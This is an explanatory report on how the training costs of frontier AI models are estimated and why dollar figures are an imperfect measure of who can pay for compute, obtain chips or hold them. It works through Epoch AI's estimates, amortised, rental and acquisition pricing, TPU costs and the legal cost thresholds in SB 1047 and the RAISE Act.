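# Training Cost as a Measure of Access to Compute in Frontier AI

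## What training cost is taken to show about access to compute

The training cost of an AI model is the money its developer spends on the computing used to produce it. Developers seldom publish this figure, so outside researchers estimate it. Many of the estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and chips. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, cost about $490 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the cost of the most expensive training run in those databases month by month. In July 2026, the highest cost was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023.

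Writers on AI policy treat training cost as evidence of who has computing power. They reason that because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, only a few organisations can train one. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, projected training runs costing more than a billion dollars by 2027 and concluded that "only the most well-funded organizations" would be able to finance them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, uses cost to explain why independent scientists cannot replicate leading models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls, uses it to judge whether a state could build its own competitive AI. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, cites the rising cost of leading models as part of a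 wider argument about the power of a few technology firms over science and work in the European Union.

Training cost is clearly some evidence of access to compute, because a developer with a $5 million budget cannot train a $490 million model unless someone else supplies the chips. But cost is a less direct measure of access than it looks. Published cost figures also cover different things, though readers can easily assume they all describe the same one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a figure of hundreds of millions of dollars for data, compute and talent, while the $490 million for Grok 4 covers only the hardware and electricity for training. The same report says the combined cost of data, compute and talent has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. *Sovereign by necessity?*, citing Epoch's modelling, gives that rate for the hardware and energy of the final training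 run.

### What a training run is, and how people measure one

A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The developer feeds the model examples (text, images, audio), and after each output an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next one slightly better. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and a shorter stage of refinement follows. The final training run is the one that produces the released model, as distinct from the experiments and failed attempts before it.

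The chips are specialised processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), such as Nvidia's H100; Google designs its own, called TPUs. Thousands of them must work on one model at once, so they sit in large data centres with fast networks between them. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing capacity they supply, and access to compute means the practical ability to use a given amount of it for one's own purposes. An organisation can get access by owning chips, renting them, or receiving a grant of time on someone else's.

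Training runs are often measured in FLOP and chip-hours. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals, and total FLOP measures how much arithmetic a run performs. In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million of them on H100s, which is a little over 100 days of work for 100,000 chips. Dividing the FLOP estimate by the chip-hour estimate gives roughly 560 trillion operations per second from each chip. That rate depends on the model of chip and on utilisation, the share of the chip's rated speed that a run achieves, so two runs of equal FLOP can need quite different numbers of chip-hours.

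The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for adding up the computing capacity of different kinds of chips. A chip with twice the rated performance of an H100 counts as two. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey of the field, puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100e.

For questions of cost, a "frontier model" is one of the most compute-intensive models at the time of its release. The number of organisations that qualify depends on whether the compute threshold is fixed or rises with the field. Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By extrapolation, Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Access to a fixed amount of compute can therefore spread quickly while access to the frontier remains as exclusive as before. *Sovereign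 by necessity?* makes a similar point, that a determined state can always build last year's model.

Inference is the use of a trained model to answer requests, such as one for a travel itinerary. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a popular service handles a great many requests, and "reasoning" models use more compute on each because they work through intermediate steps before they answer. Many chips can do both training and inference, so a company may run an enormous number of them but need so many for inference that few are left for a new training run.

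### Who could pay, who could obtain the chips, and who holds them

Readers use the dollar cost of a training run to try to answer three different questions: which organisations could pay for a run, which could obtain the chips, and which hold compute now.

Whether an organisation could pay for a training run depends on its budget and on whether it can rent the hardware or must buy it. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final run used up about $40 million in hardware value and energy, on a cluster that cost some $800 million to buy. A developer that can rent by the hour would pay closer to $40 million, while one that must build its own cluster would need about $800 million.

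Besides money, an organisation needs enough chips to be available in one connected cluster when it wants to train. Marciniak notes that large firms can reserve scarce capacity years in advance, and that a cloud provider may in practice determine how much is available to anyone else. Some evidence also suggests that money is not the tightest constraint for the strongest developers. An August 2026 case study listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* took Anthropic's expansion as a sign that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. But Anthropic is one company with unusually willing investors, so its case is weak evidence about universities or start-ups.

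Holding compute here means possessing the chips, and therefore deciding who uses them once existing contracts run out. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024 and rented what it used from cloud companies. Inferring chip ownership from the cost of OpenAI's models would therefore have credited it with chips that belonged to those companies. Even the largest known training run, Grok 4's, used only 246 million chip-hours, which the worldwide stock of 17.1 million H100e could in theory supply in about fourteen hours. We can therefore learn very little from that run about who holds the rest of the stock.

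The three answers can differ. For example, a hypothetical run that needs 50,000 connected chips for 100 days uses 120 million chip-hours, which cost $240 million at $2 each.

- Alder, a drug company, has the cash, but no cloud provider can offer it a block of that size for another eighteen months.
- Birch, an AI developer, signed a three-year rental contract in good time and can start tomorrow.
- Cedar owns the data centres where Birch's chips sit, along with several hundred thousand other chips, some of them idle. It has never trained a large model.
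- Dale, a group of universities, has almost no money, but a government has granted it four months on a national supercomputer.

Alder, Birch and Cedar could pay the estimated $240 million. Birch, Cedar and Dale could get the chips this year, though only Cedar already has any. Because these groups differ, a more accurate cost estimate would still not show who could get the chips.

Dale has real counterparts at a smaller scale. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes how the BigScience collaboration trained an openly licensed language model on publicly granted supercomputers, and how the US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC pool publicly funded computing capacity for researchers.

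### Using a model without having the compute to train one

Hardly anyone who uses a frontier model could have trained it. People easily forget this when they move from discussing "access to compute" to discussing "access to AI".

Developers let outsiders use their models in two main ways. One is a paid service, often through an application programming interface (API) that lets a customer's software send requests. The model stays on chips that the developer or its cloud provider controls. The other is an open-weight release, which lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own or rented chips. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models for 2025. API access was the most common arrangement, with 45 models, and open weights with unrestricted use were the second most common.

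The API customer uses the model on terms that the provider sets and can change, while the downloader has a copy that nobody can take back. The downloader can also study the model or train it further on new material, though running a big model still takes powerful hardware. Neither gains the means to train the next model from scratch. The downloader usually lacks even the training code, which developers did not release for 80 of those 95 models.

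Being able to use a model is limited evidence of access to the compute needed to train one. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of efficient training methods, argues that open models partly ease the cost barrier because researchers can examine their architecture, weights or code. That seems true of the barrier to studying models. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) acknowledges that open weights and rented cloud capacity make it easier to enter the market, but notes that entrants still depend on advanced chips and very large clouds. Open weights let many more people use models but leave roughly the same organizations able to train at the frontier. Even the use of models is uneven, because leading companies have more capable systems internally than the ones they sell, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*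 observes.

The difference has a physical cause. While one user occupies a given amount of chip capacity, no one else can use it, whereas a file of weights can be copied a million times without taking anything from those who already have it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who wants to run computations on AI chips must either possess them or rent the right to use them, and that whoever possesses a chip can generally exclude others.

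### Cost as a proxy

Training cost is a measurable proxy for access to compute, which cannot be measured directly. Like any proxy, it can mislead in two ways, which have very different consequences.

Suppose a fire warden outside a building wants to know how many people are inside. She could estimate the number from how much electricity the building draws. That estimate is noisy, too high on some days and too low on others. The errors tend to cancel out over many days, but on the day of the fire she can't tell which way the estimate is off. She could instead count the coats in the cloakroom. A few people always keep their coats with them, so she knows her count will be too low. This bias is useful because its direction is known. If she counts forty coats, there are at least forty people inside, as long as nobody has hung up two.

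Let T be the true quantity and P the proxy, with P = T + e. If the error e can take either sign and any size, P puts no limit on T. If e is never positive, then T ≥ P, so P is a lower bound. Real proxies usually have both kinds of error. If the warden might also miscount by up to k coats, she can still claim that T ≥ P − k, but she needs to know k.

Some errors in training cost estimates could go in either direction, while others lean one way. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's chip-hours largely from xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as often vague, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Estimates based on cloud companies' listed rental prices lean one way. Cottier and colleagues found them about twice as high on average as estimates based on hardware and energy costs. They expect the rental method to overstate what frontier developers pay, because those developers mostly own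 their chips or have private deals.

Those are errors in the cost, but the more important error is in inferring access from it. Cost would give a lower bound on concentration if everything the price ignores, such as a shortage of chips, only removed organisations from the list of those able to train. Dale is a counterexample, because it trains its model without appearing on any list of organisations that could pay.

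Researchers use training cost because companies don't publish the figures needed to measure compute directly. Measuring compute itself would be better, and it is physically possible. Sastry and colleagues stress that chips can be counted, and that their speed, memory and communication bandwidth can be measured. But Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld parameter counts (the number of weights), dataset sizes and training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Rental contracts are mostly private as well.

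Enough information still becomes public to support an estimate. Analysts can multiply the number of chips by their running time and probable speed, or calculate the number of operations from the model's size and training data. If neither method works, they can guess from the model's benchmark scores, which is less direct. For their cost study, Cottier and colleagues took training times, chip types, chip numbers and utilisation from developers' own publications where they could. They also collected 142 historical prices for 24 kinds of hardware, of which 90 were rental prices and the rest purchase prices. Multiplying chip-hours by the price per chip-hour gives a cost. Few ministers or university presidents have a sense of how much computation 5×10²⁶ FLOP is, but they can compare a cost with a budget.

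Because the estimate of compute comes before the price, the dollar figure contains no information about chips that was not already in the chip-hours. The price can be compared with budgets, which bears directly on who could pay. It cannot show who had reserved the chips or whose building they were in.

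## How a training run is given a dollar figure

The dollar figure for a training run depends on the method used to price the chips. An estimate can count the value the chips lose during the run, the price of renting them from a cloud company for the same hours, or the full price of buying the cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs in all three ways, and their highest figure for GPT-4 was twenty times their lowest. A training cost quoted without its method is therefore very hard to compare with a budget.

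### One run at three prices

A hypothetical run shows why the dollar figures differ. A developer trains a model on 10,000 chips running 24 hours a day for 90 days. Each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and networking, and was a year old when training began. The run uses 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours.

The acquisition cost is the easiest to work out:

acquisition cost = price per chip × number of chips

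The acquisition cost here is 10,000 × $40,000 = $400 million. It does not depend on the length of the run, so a single day of training on the same cluster would have the same acquisition cost.

The rental cost does depend on time:

rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

At $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $54 million. Cloud companies include electricity and networking in their hourly price, so the total already covers both.

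The amortised cost takes more steps. After the run the developer still has 10,000 working chips, so this method charges only for the value they lost during the 90 days. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value because newer chips do more computing for the same money. From an earlier study of GPU prices, they set the rate of loss, r, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a chip's value falls each year by a factor of 10^0.14, which is about 1.38. The first step is to find what each chip was worth when the run began:

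start value per chip = price per chip ÷ 10^(r × age in years)

A year-old chip that cost $40,000 is worth about $29,000, or 72% of its price. The second step is to find how much of that value the run used up:

amortised cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

A year has 8,760 hours, so the term in brackets converts 21.6 million chip-hours into about 2,466 chip-years. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so r × ln 10, the yearly rate at which the chips are losing value when the run starts, is about 0.32. The formula gives about $23 million.

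This second formula is approximate because it treats the loss of value as a straight line when it is really a curve. The exact calculation gives $22.1 million. Cottier and colleagues preferred the approximation because it requires only the number of chip-hours, which outsiders can often estimate without knowing how many chips a developer used or for how long.

Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

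For its Grok 4 estimate, Epoch AI took the H100's maximum power of 700 watts and multiplied it by 2.03 to include the other hardware in the cluster. It then multiplied by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips seldom draw their maximum power. The result is about 1.28 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour. If the invented run used the same chips and paid ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $2.8 million.

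| Method | Cost of the invented run | Who would face this cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised hardware | $23 million, or about $26 million with electricity | An owner with other work for the chips before and after the run |
| Rental | $54 million | A developer that can rent the whole cluster for 90 days at $2.50 per chip-hour |
| Acquisition | $400 million | A newcomer that has to buy the cluster |

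All three figures help show who could pay for a training run, but each applies to organisations in a different position. The amortised cost is the least useful to an outsider, because only an organisation that has already spent $400 million can train this model for $23 million.

None of these cost figures shows who could obtain the chips. The acquisition cost comes closest to measuring who holds compute, because it corresponds to a specific number of chips, though a cloud company rather than the developer may have owned them.

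The three costs also respond differently when the run changes. If 20,000 chips did the same work in 45 days, the amortised and rental costs would stay the same because the number of chip-hours would not change, but the acquisition cost would double to $800 million. If the original 10,000 chips ran for 180 days, the rental cost would rise to $108 million and the acquisition cost would not change. The age of the chips affects only the amortised cost, which would be about $32 million with new chips and $17 million with two-year-old ones for the same computation. An amortised cost can therefore be low simply because the developer trained on old hardware.

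### What estimators do when developers are silent

In the invented run every input is known. For real models, estimators have to fill in a good deal themselves, beginning with the chip-hours.

Epoch AI uses Llama 2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, to show how chip-hours relate to FLOP. Meta reported 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia's A100. At a rated speed of about 312 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation, that comes to 7.7×10²³ FLOP.

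A second way to estimate training compute uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Llama 2-70B has 70 billion weights and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4×10²³ FLOP. The two estimates differ by less than 10%, but Epoch chose this model because it is one of the best documented, so they may agree less closely for other models.

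When a developer discloses less, the estimator may have to calculate chip-hours from FLOP and guess the utilisation. Epoch's database gives the standard measure of utilisation for only 63 of its 3,731 models. An estimator who guessed 40% when the true figure was 30% would understate the chip-hours, and so the cost, by a quarter.

The hardware price also has to be partly estimated. Cottier and colleagues looked up the earliest known price of each GPU. If they found only the price of a single chip, they multiplied it by 1.64, the average for three Nvidia chips with known server prices, to cover the rest of the server. They multiplied again by 1.23 for the network that joins the servers. A GPU that sold for $20,000 on its own would count as roughly $40,000, as in the invented run. They left out loan interest and the cost of the building. Google does not sell its TPUs, so for those they estimated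 the production cost.

The cost estimate depends on dates because chips lose value with age. Cottier and colleagues assumed that GPUs reached their buyers 90 days after going on sale, and that a developer finished training 60 days before publishing a model. If they did not know how long training took, they used 33 days, the median of the known cases. Other reasonable assumptions lowered the estimates by 4% on average or raised them by 10%.

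The rate at which chips lose value, r, has less influence on the estimated cost than one might expect. At a faster rate, chips are worth less when the run begins but lose a larger share of their value during it, and these effects partly cancel. Lowering r from 0.14 to 0.10 orders of magnitude a year reduced the costs by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. An International Energy Agency index reproduced by Stanford HAI gives some independent support for 0.14. In that index, the cost of GPU computation falls from 1 in 2006 to 0.002 in 2024, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year.

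For the rental method, Cottier and colleagues first had to guess which cloud provider's prices applied to each model. They used Google Cloud's prices for Google's models and Microsoft Azure's for OpenAI's, taking the price closest in date to when the developer probably obtained the hardware. They also asked several cloud companies for quotes, which showed that real prices could be well below the public ones. They therefore used the price for a three-year commitment by default, even for developers who may have committed to less. With this discount, their rental costs are still about twice the amortised ones.

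Cottier and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the final figures by running a simulation that varied all the inputs at once. For models trained on GPUs, the 90% range for acquisition cost ran from half the estimate to twice the estimate. For amortised cost with energy, it was wider, from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate. Epoch's documentation, which uses the amortised method, gives the cost of Llama 2-70B as $1,102,561.19, but the uncertainty is too large for the figure to be reliable even to the nearest hundred thousand dollars.

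Cost estimates can rarely be checked against a real bill, and Cottier and colleagues found only two models for which they could try. Meta's training log for OPT-175B records 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gave $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million, both too low. For BLOOM, the BigScience collaboration's model, they allotted part of the project's grant to the final run according to the energy it used. That gave about $1.2 million, between the amortised estimate of $0.8 million and the rental estimate of $2 million. These comparisons suggest that errors of a factor of two are common, but they are weak evidence about the methods' accuracy at the frontier, because both models date from 2022 and cost hundreds of times less than Grok 4.

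### Three levels, one growth rate

Cottier and colleagues applied these methods to models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023. They started with 796 notable models and kept the 276 from that period that had a compute estimate. From these they selected the 41 that were each among the ten most compute-intensive models when released.

The amortised cost of these models, including energy, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that pace, costs double about every nine months. GPT-4 had the highest amortised cost, at $40 million, compared with $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rental and acquisition costs each grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. Acquisition costs were ten to a hundred times as high as amortised costs.

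The choice of method greatly affects the estimated cost of training but hardly affects how fast that cost grows. If an estimator doubles the price of every chip-hour, the estimates all rise but their growth rate stays the same. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the cost estimate for any one model. It still depends on whether the sample includes models trained on Google's TPUs, whose production costs are estimated. Nearly half of the 41 models ran on TPUs, and when Cottier and colleagues removed those models, growth rose to about a factor of three a year.

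Older versions of these numbers still circulate. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarised the first version of the study, which covered 45 models and found rental costs growing by a factor of 2.6. The February 2025 revision left the main growth rate at 2.4. Its confidence interval is not directly comparable with the original 2.0 to 3.1, because the narrower revised interval is a 90% interval and the original was a 95% one. In September 2025, Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2025) still used the June 2024 data, which does little harm because the changes were small.

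Mixing methods is more misleading. The 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index used rental prices, and Voronoi, a site for data graphics, reports the Index's estimate for GPT-4 as more than $78 million. The amortised estimate is $40 million. Epoch AI worked on both, and the gap is the usual difference between renting and amortising rather than one team's correction of another.

Mixing methods causes a larger error when people measure change over time. Tom's Hardware, reporting on the 2025 AI Index, gives $170 million for Meta's flagship model. That is a little more than double the AI Index's $78 million estimate for GPT-4, but more than four times the amortised estimate of $40 million, so switching methods nearly doubles the apparent growth.

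### Grok 4 and the missing models of 2026

The best-documented recent estimate is $490 million for Grok 4. Epoch AI used two methods, both starting from 246 million H100-hours, and they gave the same median. In the first, Epoch multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. In the second, it estimated how much value the chips lost during the run and added electricity at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The run used about 310 million kilowatt-hours, so electricity cost $25 million to $62 million, and nearly all of the rest is hardware.

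The agreement between the two methods suggests that about $2 was a fair price for an hour of an H100, whether a developer rented or owned it. It doesn't confirm the number of chip-hours, because both methods use the same figure, which Epoch inferred from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's account of how far it had scaled up. If the true number were half as large, both cost estimates would be too high by a factor of two and would still agree.

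The number of chips alone is an even poorer basis for an estimate. A Tom's Hardware article puts Grok 2 at $107 million and suggests that Grok 3 could have cost $1 billion or more, apparently because xAI was said to have used ten times as many GPUs. Ten times the chips means ten times the chip-hours only if the run lasts as long and the chips are of the same kind. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, a larger run than Grok 3, is $500 million.

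OpenAI rented its chips in 2024, so Epoch AI used only cloud prices to estimate the company's training costs. It put the final training runs of the models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5, at about $500 million in total. The rental method is sensible here because OpenAI did pay rent for its chips. However, the most realistic figure for a company that owns its data centres would come from a different method, so comparing that figure with OpenAI's would not be fair.

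Estimates for 2026 are much harder to find. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 report has figures for the compute, power and carbon emissions of training runs, but its sections on models and computing give no training costs in dollars, unlike the AI Index of 2024 and 2025. Epoch's list of its work on AI finance, *The finances of AI*, has ten entries from May to November 2026, on topics such as chip sales, revenue and the compute spending of whole companies. None is primarily about the cost of a particular model.

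Epoch AI's database still has a field for training cost, but only 225 of its 3,731 models (6%) have an entry there, while 1,429 have a compute estimate. In July 2026, the record cost that Poleg takes from this database was still roughly ten times GPT-4's, which is about the ratio that Grok 4's estimated cost would give. So if the database had costs for any closed models from the first half of 2026, none set a clear new record.

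If the cost of the largest run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it would have risen about eighteenfold by July 2026. A tenfold rise could mean that growth has slowed, or that the most expensive runs are missing from Poleg's chart, which shows the highest cost estimated so far and so leaves out runs whose cost no one has estimated. The second explanation looks more likely, because Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's total compute spending is growing by a factor of four a year and OpenAI's by a factor of three, although much of that money goes to things other than final training runs.

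Even when a closed model has a compute estimate, the estimate may be too rough to convert into a useful dollar figure. Epoch AI expects its "confident" estimates to be right within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. It marks its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, as speculative. For example, if a run appears to cost $100 million but its compute estimate may be off by a factor of 30 either way, the true cost could be anywhere from about $3 million to $3 billion.

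Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch inferred from this that the run used between 1.1×10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Using a price per chip-hour to convert that compute back into dollars would reproduce Anthropic's figure with some extra error, so the result would not be an independent estimate of the cost.

These gaps distort the picture of access in two directions. The highest published cost is probably lower than the highest real one, so the frontier looks cheaper to reach than it is. But a count of organisations with a run above, say, $200 million will be too low, because it omits those whose runs nobody has priced. Developers who disclose details of their hardware are also more likely to appear in the published record. Grok 4 may have the highest published cost partly because xAI disclosed enough for Epoch to estimate it.

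### The $100 million line

The choice of method has legal consequences when lawmakers write a training cost into a statute. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have placed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required all developers, including those that owned their chips, to use the rental method, calculating cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

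Using a market price made sense because it costs a training run the same way whether the company owns its data centres or rents them. Under an amortised test, a company with its own data centres could report half the cost that a renting competitor reported for training the same model.

Whether GPT-4 crosses the threshold depends on how cost is defined. Its amortised cost of $40 million and the AI Index's rental estimate of about $78 million are both below it, while its acquisition cost of $800 million is far above it. The estimates are also too imprecise to say with confidence which side GPT-4 falls on. Under the error range that Cottier and colleagues give for amortised costs on GPUs, the $40 million figure could be anywhere from $12 million to $160 million. A developer knows its own chip-hours and would face much less uncertainty, but a regulator or journalist checking its claim from outside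 would face all of it.

The bill would not have covered GPT-4 in any case, because it applied only to models that also used more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took around 1 to 4×10²⁵ FLOP.

The two tests were closer than they appear. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 49 million H100-hours at the rate implied by Epoch's figures for Grok 4. At $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, that costs between $93 million and $108 million, almost exactly the dollar threshold. The two tests would soon have diverged. If computing keeps getting cheaper by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, the same run costs about $71 million after one year and $51 million after two. A fixed dollar threshold therefore gradually stops covering runs of a size it once covered, while a fixed FLOP threshold continues to cover them.

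The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 also relied on a compute cost of $100 million. Amendments replaced this with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue for the developer and kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its models. California had already taken the same approach in Senate Bill 53, the narrower law that followed the veto. Revenue is far easier to check than the cost of a training run, since companies already record it in their accounts. But it is a poorer guide to compute, because a well-funded new company could train a very large model before it had any customers.

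## Why developers pay different prices for the same chips

The amortised and acquisition methods both start from a price per chip. Outside estimators usually apply one price to every buyer of a given chip, but actual prices vary. Most developers buy from Nvidia at several times what the hardware costs to make, and the biggest customers get a few per cent off. Google designs its own chips, so it avoids paying most of Nvidia's profit margin. Chinese developers often can't legally buy the best chips. As a result, training runs that use the same amount of computing can cost different amounts.

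### From the factory to the cluster

Cottier and colleagues estimate that an H100 cluster costs $8,665 per GPU to manufacture. This covers the chip, at about $5,300, and each GPU's share of the server and network. They give no sale price for the H100. Epoch AI's work on who owns AI chips uses a price of $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU for CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips, in late 2025. CoreWeave was mostly buying newer chips by then, so the fourfold gap between the two figures is only a rough guide to the supplier's markup.

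Nvidia's accounts provide a check on Epoch's range. In the quarter ending on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8%, which is the share of revenue left after paying the direct cost of its products. At that margin it charges about $3.97 for each dollar of production cost, so hardware that cost $8,665 to make would sell for about $34,000. This is within Epoch's range, though partly by luck, because the margin covers everything Nvidia sold in late 2026, whereas the H100 came out in 2022.

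The markup also changes. According to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), Nvidia expected a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter. If production costs stayed the same, a margin of 71.5% would mean the same hardware sold for about 12% less. But the margin could equally fall to that level because production costs rose by 13% while buyers paid the same prices.

The server and network roughly double the price of a chip. The A100, the H100's predecessor, sold for $15,000 in 2020, or about $31,000 with its share of the server and network. Across the frontier models that Cottier and colleagues studied, chips made up 44% of the amortised hardware and energy cost, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%. The server share is uncertain for later chips. One cost breakdown of an H100 server implies that the whole server costs about 1.4 times as much as its chips. Cottier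 and colleagues would use their average of 1.64, and the lower factor would cut the estimated price of a cluster by 15%.

### Pricing a chip that nobody sells

A company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's margin but has to pay for the design work. Nvidia can spread that cost over very large sales. Its operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, only 8% of revenue. The same design work adds more to the cost of each chip at a company that makes fewer of them. Google also pays Broadcom to help design its TPUs. Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025.

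TPUs have no sale price to look up, so Cottier and colleagues estimated their cost in two ways. The TPU v4 of 2021 illustrates both methods.

The first way to estimate the TPU v4's manufacturing cost starts from a bill of materials, a list of what the parts of an H100 system cost. The researchers multiplied the $8,665 manufacturing cost by 0.28, because a TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's rated performance, and then by 1.48, because the same performance cost more in 2021 than when the H100 came out. After they removed the cost of the rest of the server, the chip came to about $2,200. They consider this estimate low because it leaves out research, Google's smaller production volumes and the expense of working with Broadcom. It also assumes that, apart from the date adjustment, manufacturing cost is proportional to performance, which need not be true.

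The second way is to estimate what Google could have charged for the chip. Cottier and colleagues compared the TPU v4 with GPUs of similar performance and release date, and arrived at about $12,100. They consider this estimate high because GPU prices include the seller's markup, which Google doesn't pay on its own chips.

The high estimate is 5.5 times the low one. Cottier and colleagues used the geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together, which is about $5,200. Their estimates for the other three TPU versions were also around $5,000. A geometric mean is a reasonable compromise between figures that differ by a multiple, but there is no evidence that Google's real cost is in the middle. Their 90% range for the amortised cost of a model trained on TPUs runs from 0.2 to 5 times the estimate. For Gemini Ultra, estimated at $30 million, that range is $6 million to $150 million.

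Epoch AI reports that Broadcom plans to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic. Those sales would give the TPU a market price, which may be better evidence of its cost. But that price would include a seller's margin, so it would overstate what Google itself pays.

Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the measured growth in training costs from a factor of 2.4 a year to about 3. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, costs would reach about $1.1 billion by the start of 2027 at the lower rate and about $2.6 billion at the higher rate.

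Doubtful TPU prices may not fully explain the difference. If every TPU price were wrong by the same factor, the growth rate would change only if Google's models were bunched in certain years. Leaving out TPUs also removes the models trained on them, some of which were among the largest of their time. The higher rate is probably the better guide for a developer that has to buy GPUs, though it is based on only 22 models.

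### The same computing at a third of the cost

Consider two hypothetical developers, Elm and Fir, whose chips are equally fast. Elm designs its own and pays $10,000 for each, including the server and network. Fir buys GPUs at $30,000 each on the same basis. These prices are close to what the estimates above imply for a TPU v4 and an A100. Each developer trains a model with 21.6 million chip-hours on new chips, and the amortised method gives these hardware costs:

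| Run | Price per chip | Chip-hours | Amortised hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | $30,000 | 21.6 million | $24 million |
| Elm | $10,000 | 21.6 million | $8 million |
| Elm, with a run twice as large | $10,000 | 43.2 million | $16 million |

The first two runs used the same amount of compute, but anyone comparing them by cost would conclude that Fir had used three times as much as Elm. If Elm doubled its run, it would use twice as much compute as Fir and still rank below it by cost. The costs would match only if Elm's run were three times as large as Fir's.

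The rental method would correct the ranking, but it would hide Elm's low price, which is a real advantage. With $300 million, Fir can buy 10,000 chips and Elm can get 30,000.

Something similar may have happened with Gemini Ultra and GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that Gemini Ultra's amortised cost was $10 million lower than GPT-4's, but that its cluster needed about 35 megawatts of power, the most of any in their study. Power capacity depends on the number and type of chips, not how long they ran, so this doesn't prove that Gemini Ultra used more compute. It does suggest that Google's position at the frontier is stronger than its training costs imply. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, largely because of its TPUs.

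### Discounts, queues and loans

Even developers that buy the same Nvidia chip may pay different prices. Epoch AI cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. Epoch needed to know how many more chips this bought them than the average price would suggest. If d is the discount and h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, then:

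chips per dollar, relative to the average = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If hyperscalers buy about half of all chips at a 10% discount, the average price is 0.95 of the full price. A hyperscaler then gets about 1.06 times as many chips for its money as it would at the average price (0.95 ÷ 0.90), and about 11% more than a customer paying the full price. That 11% advantage is small compared with Elm's threefold one, and far smaller than the error in most cost estimates.

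Press reports can be a poor guide to what a company pays. Epoch AI describes two reported orders, each for 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Google's was reported to be worth about $15 billion, or $37,500 a chip, while the Financial Times put Oracle's at $40 billion, or $100,000 a chip. Epoch doubts that Oracle's total covers only the chips, because complete racks with networking usually cost less than $50,000 per GPU. It suggests the total may include a later expansion or equipment other than computers.

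A chip's delivery date can matter more than a discount on its price. Under the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, a $40,000 chip that arrives six months late is worth only about $34,000 on arrival. The buyer still pays the full $40,000, so the delay loses them 15%, which is more than hyperscalers save through their discount. Epoch thinks that hyperscalers may get new chips first, and that at least some smaller cloud companies do too.

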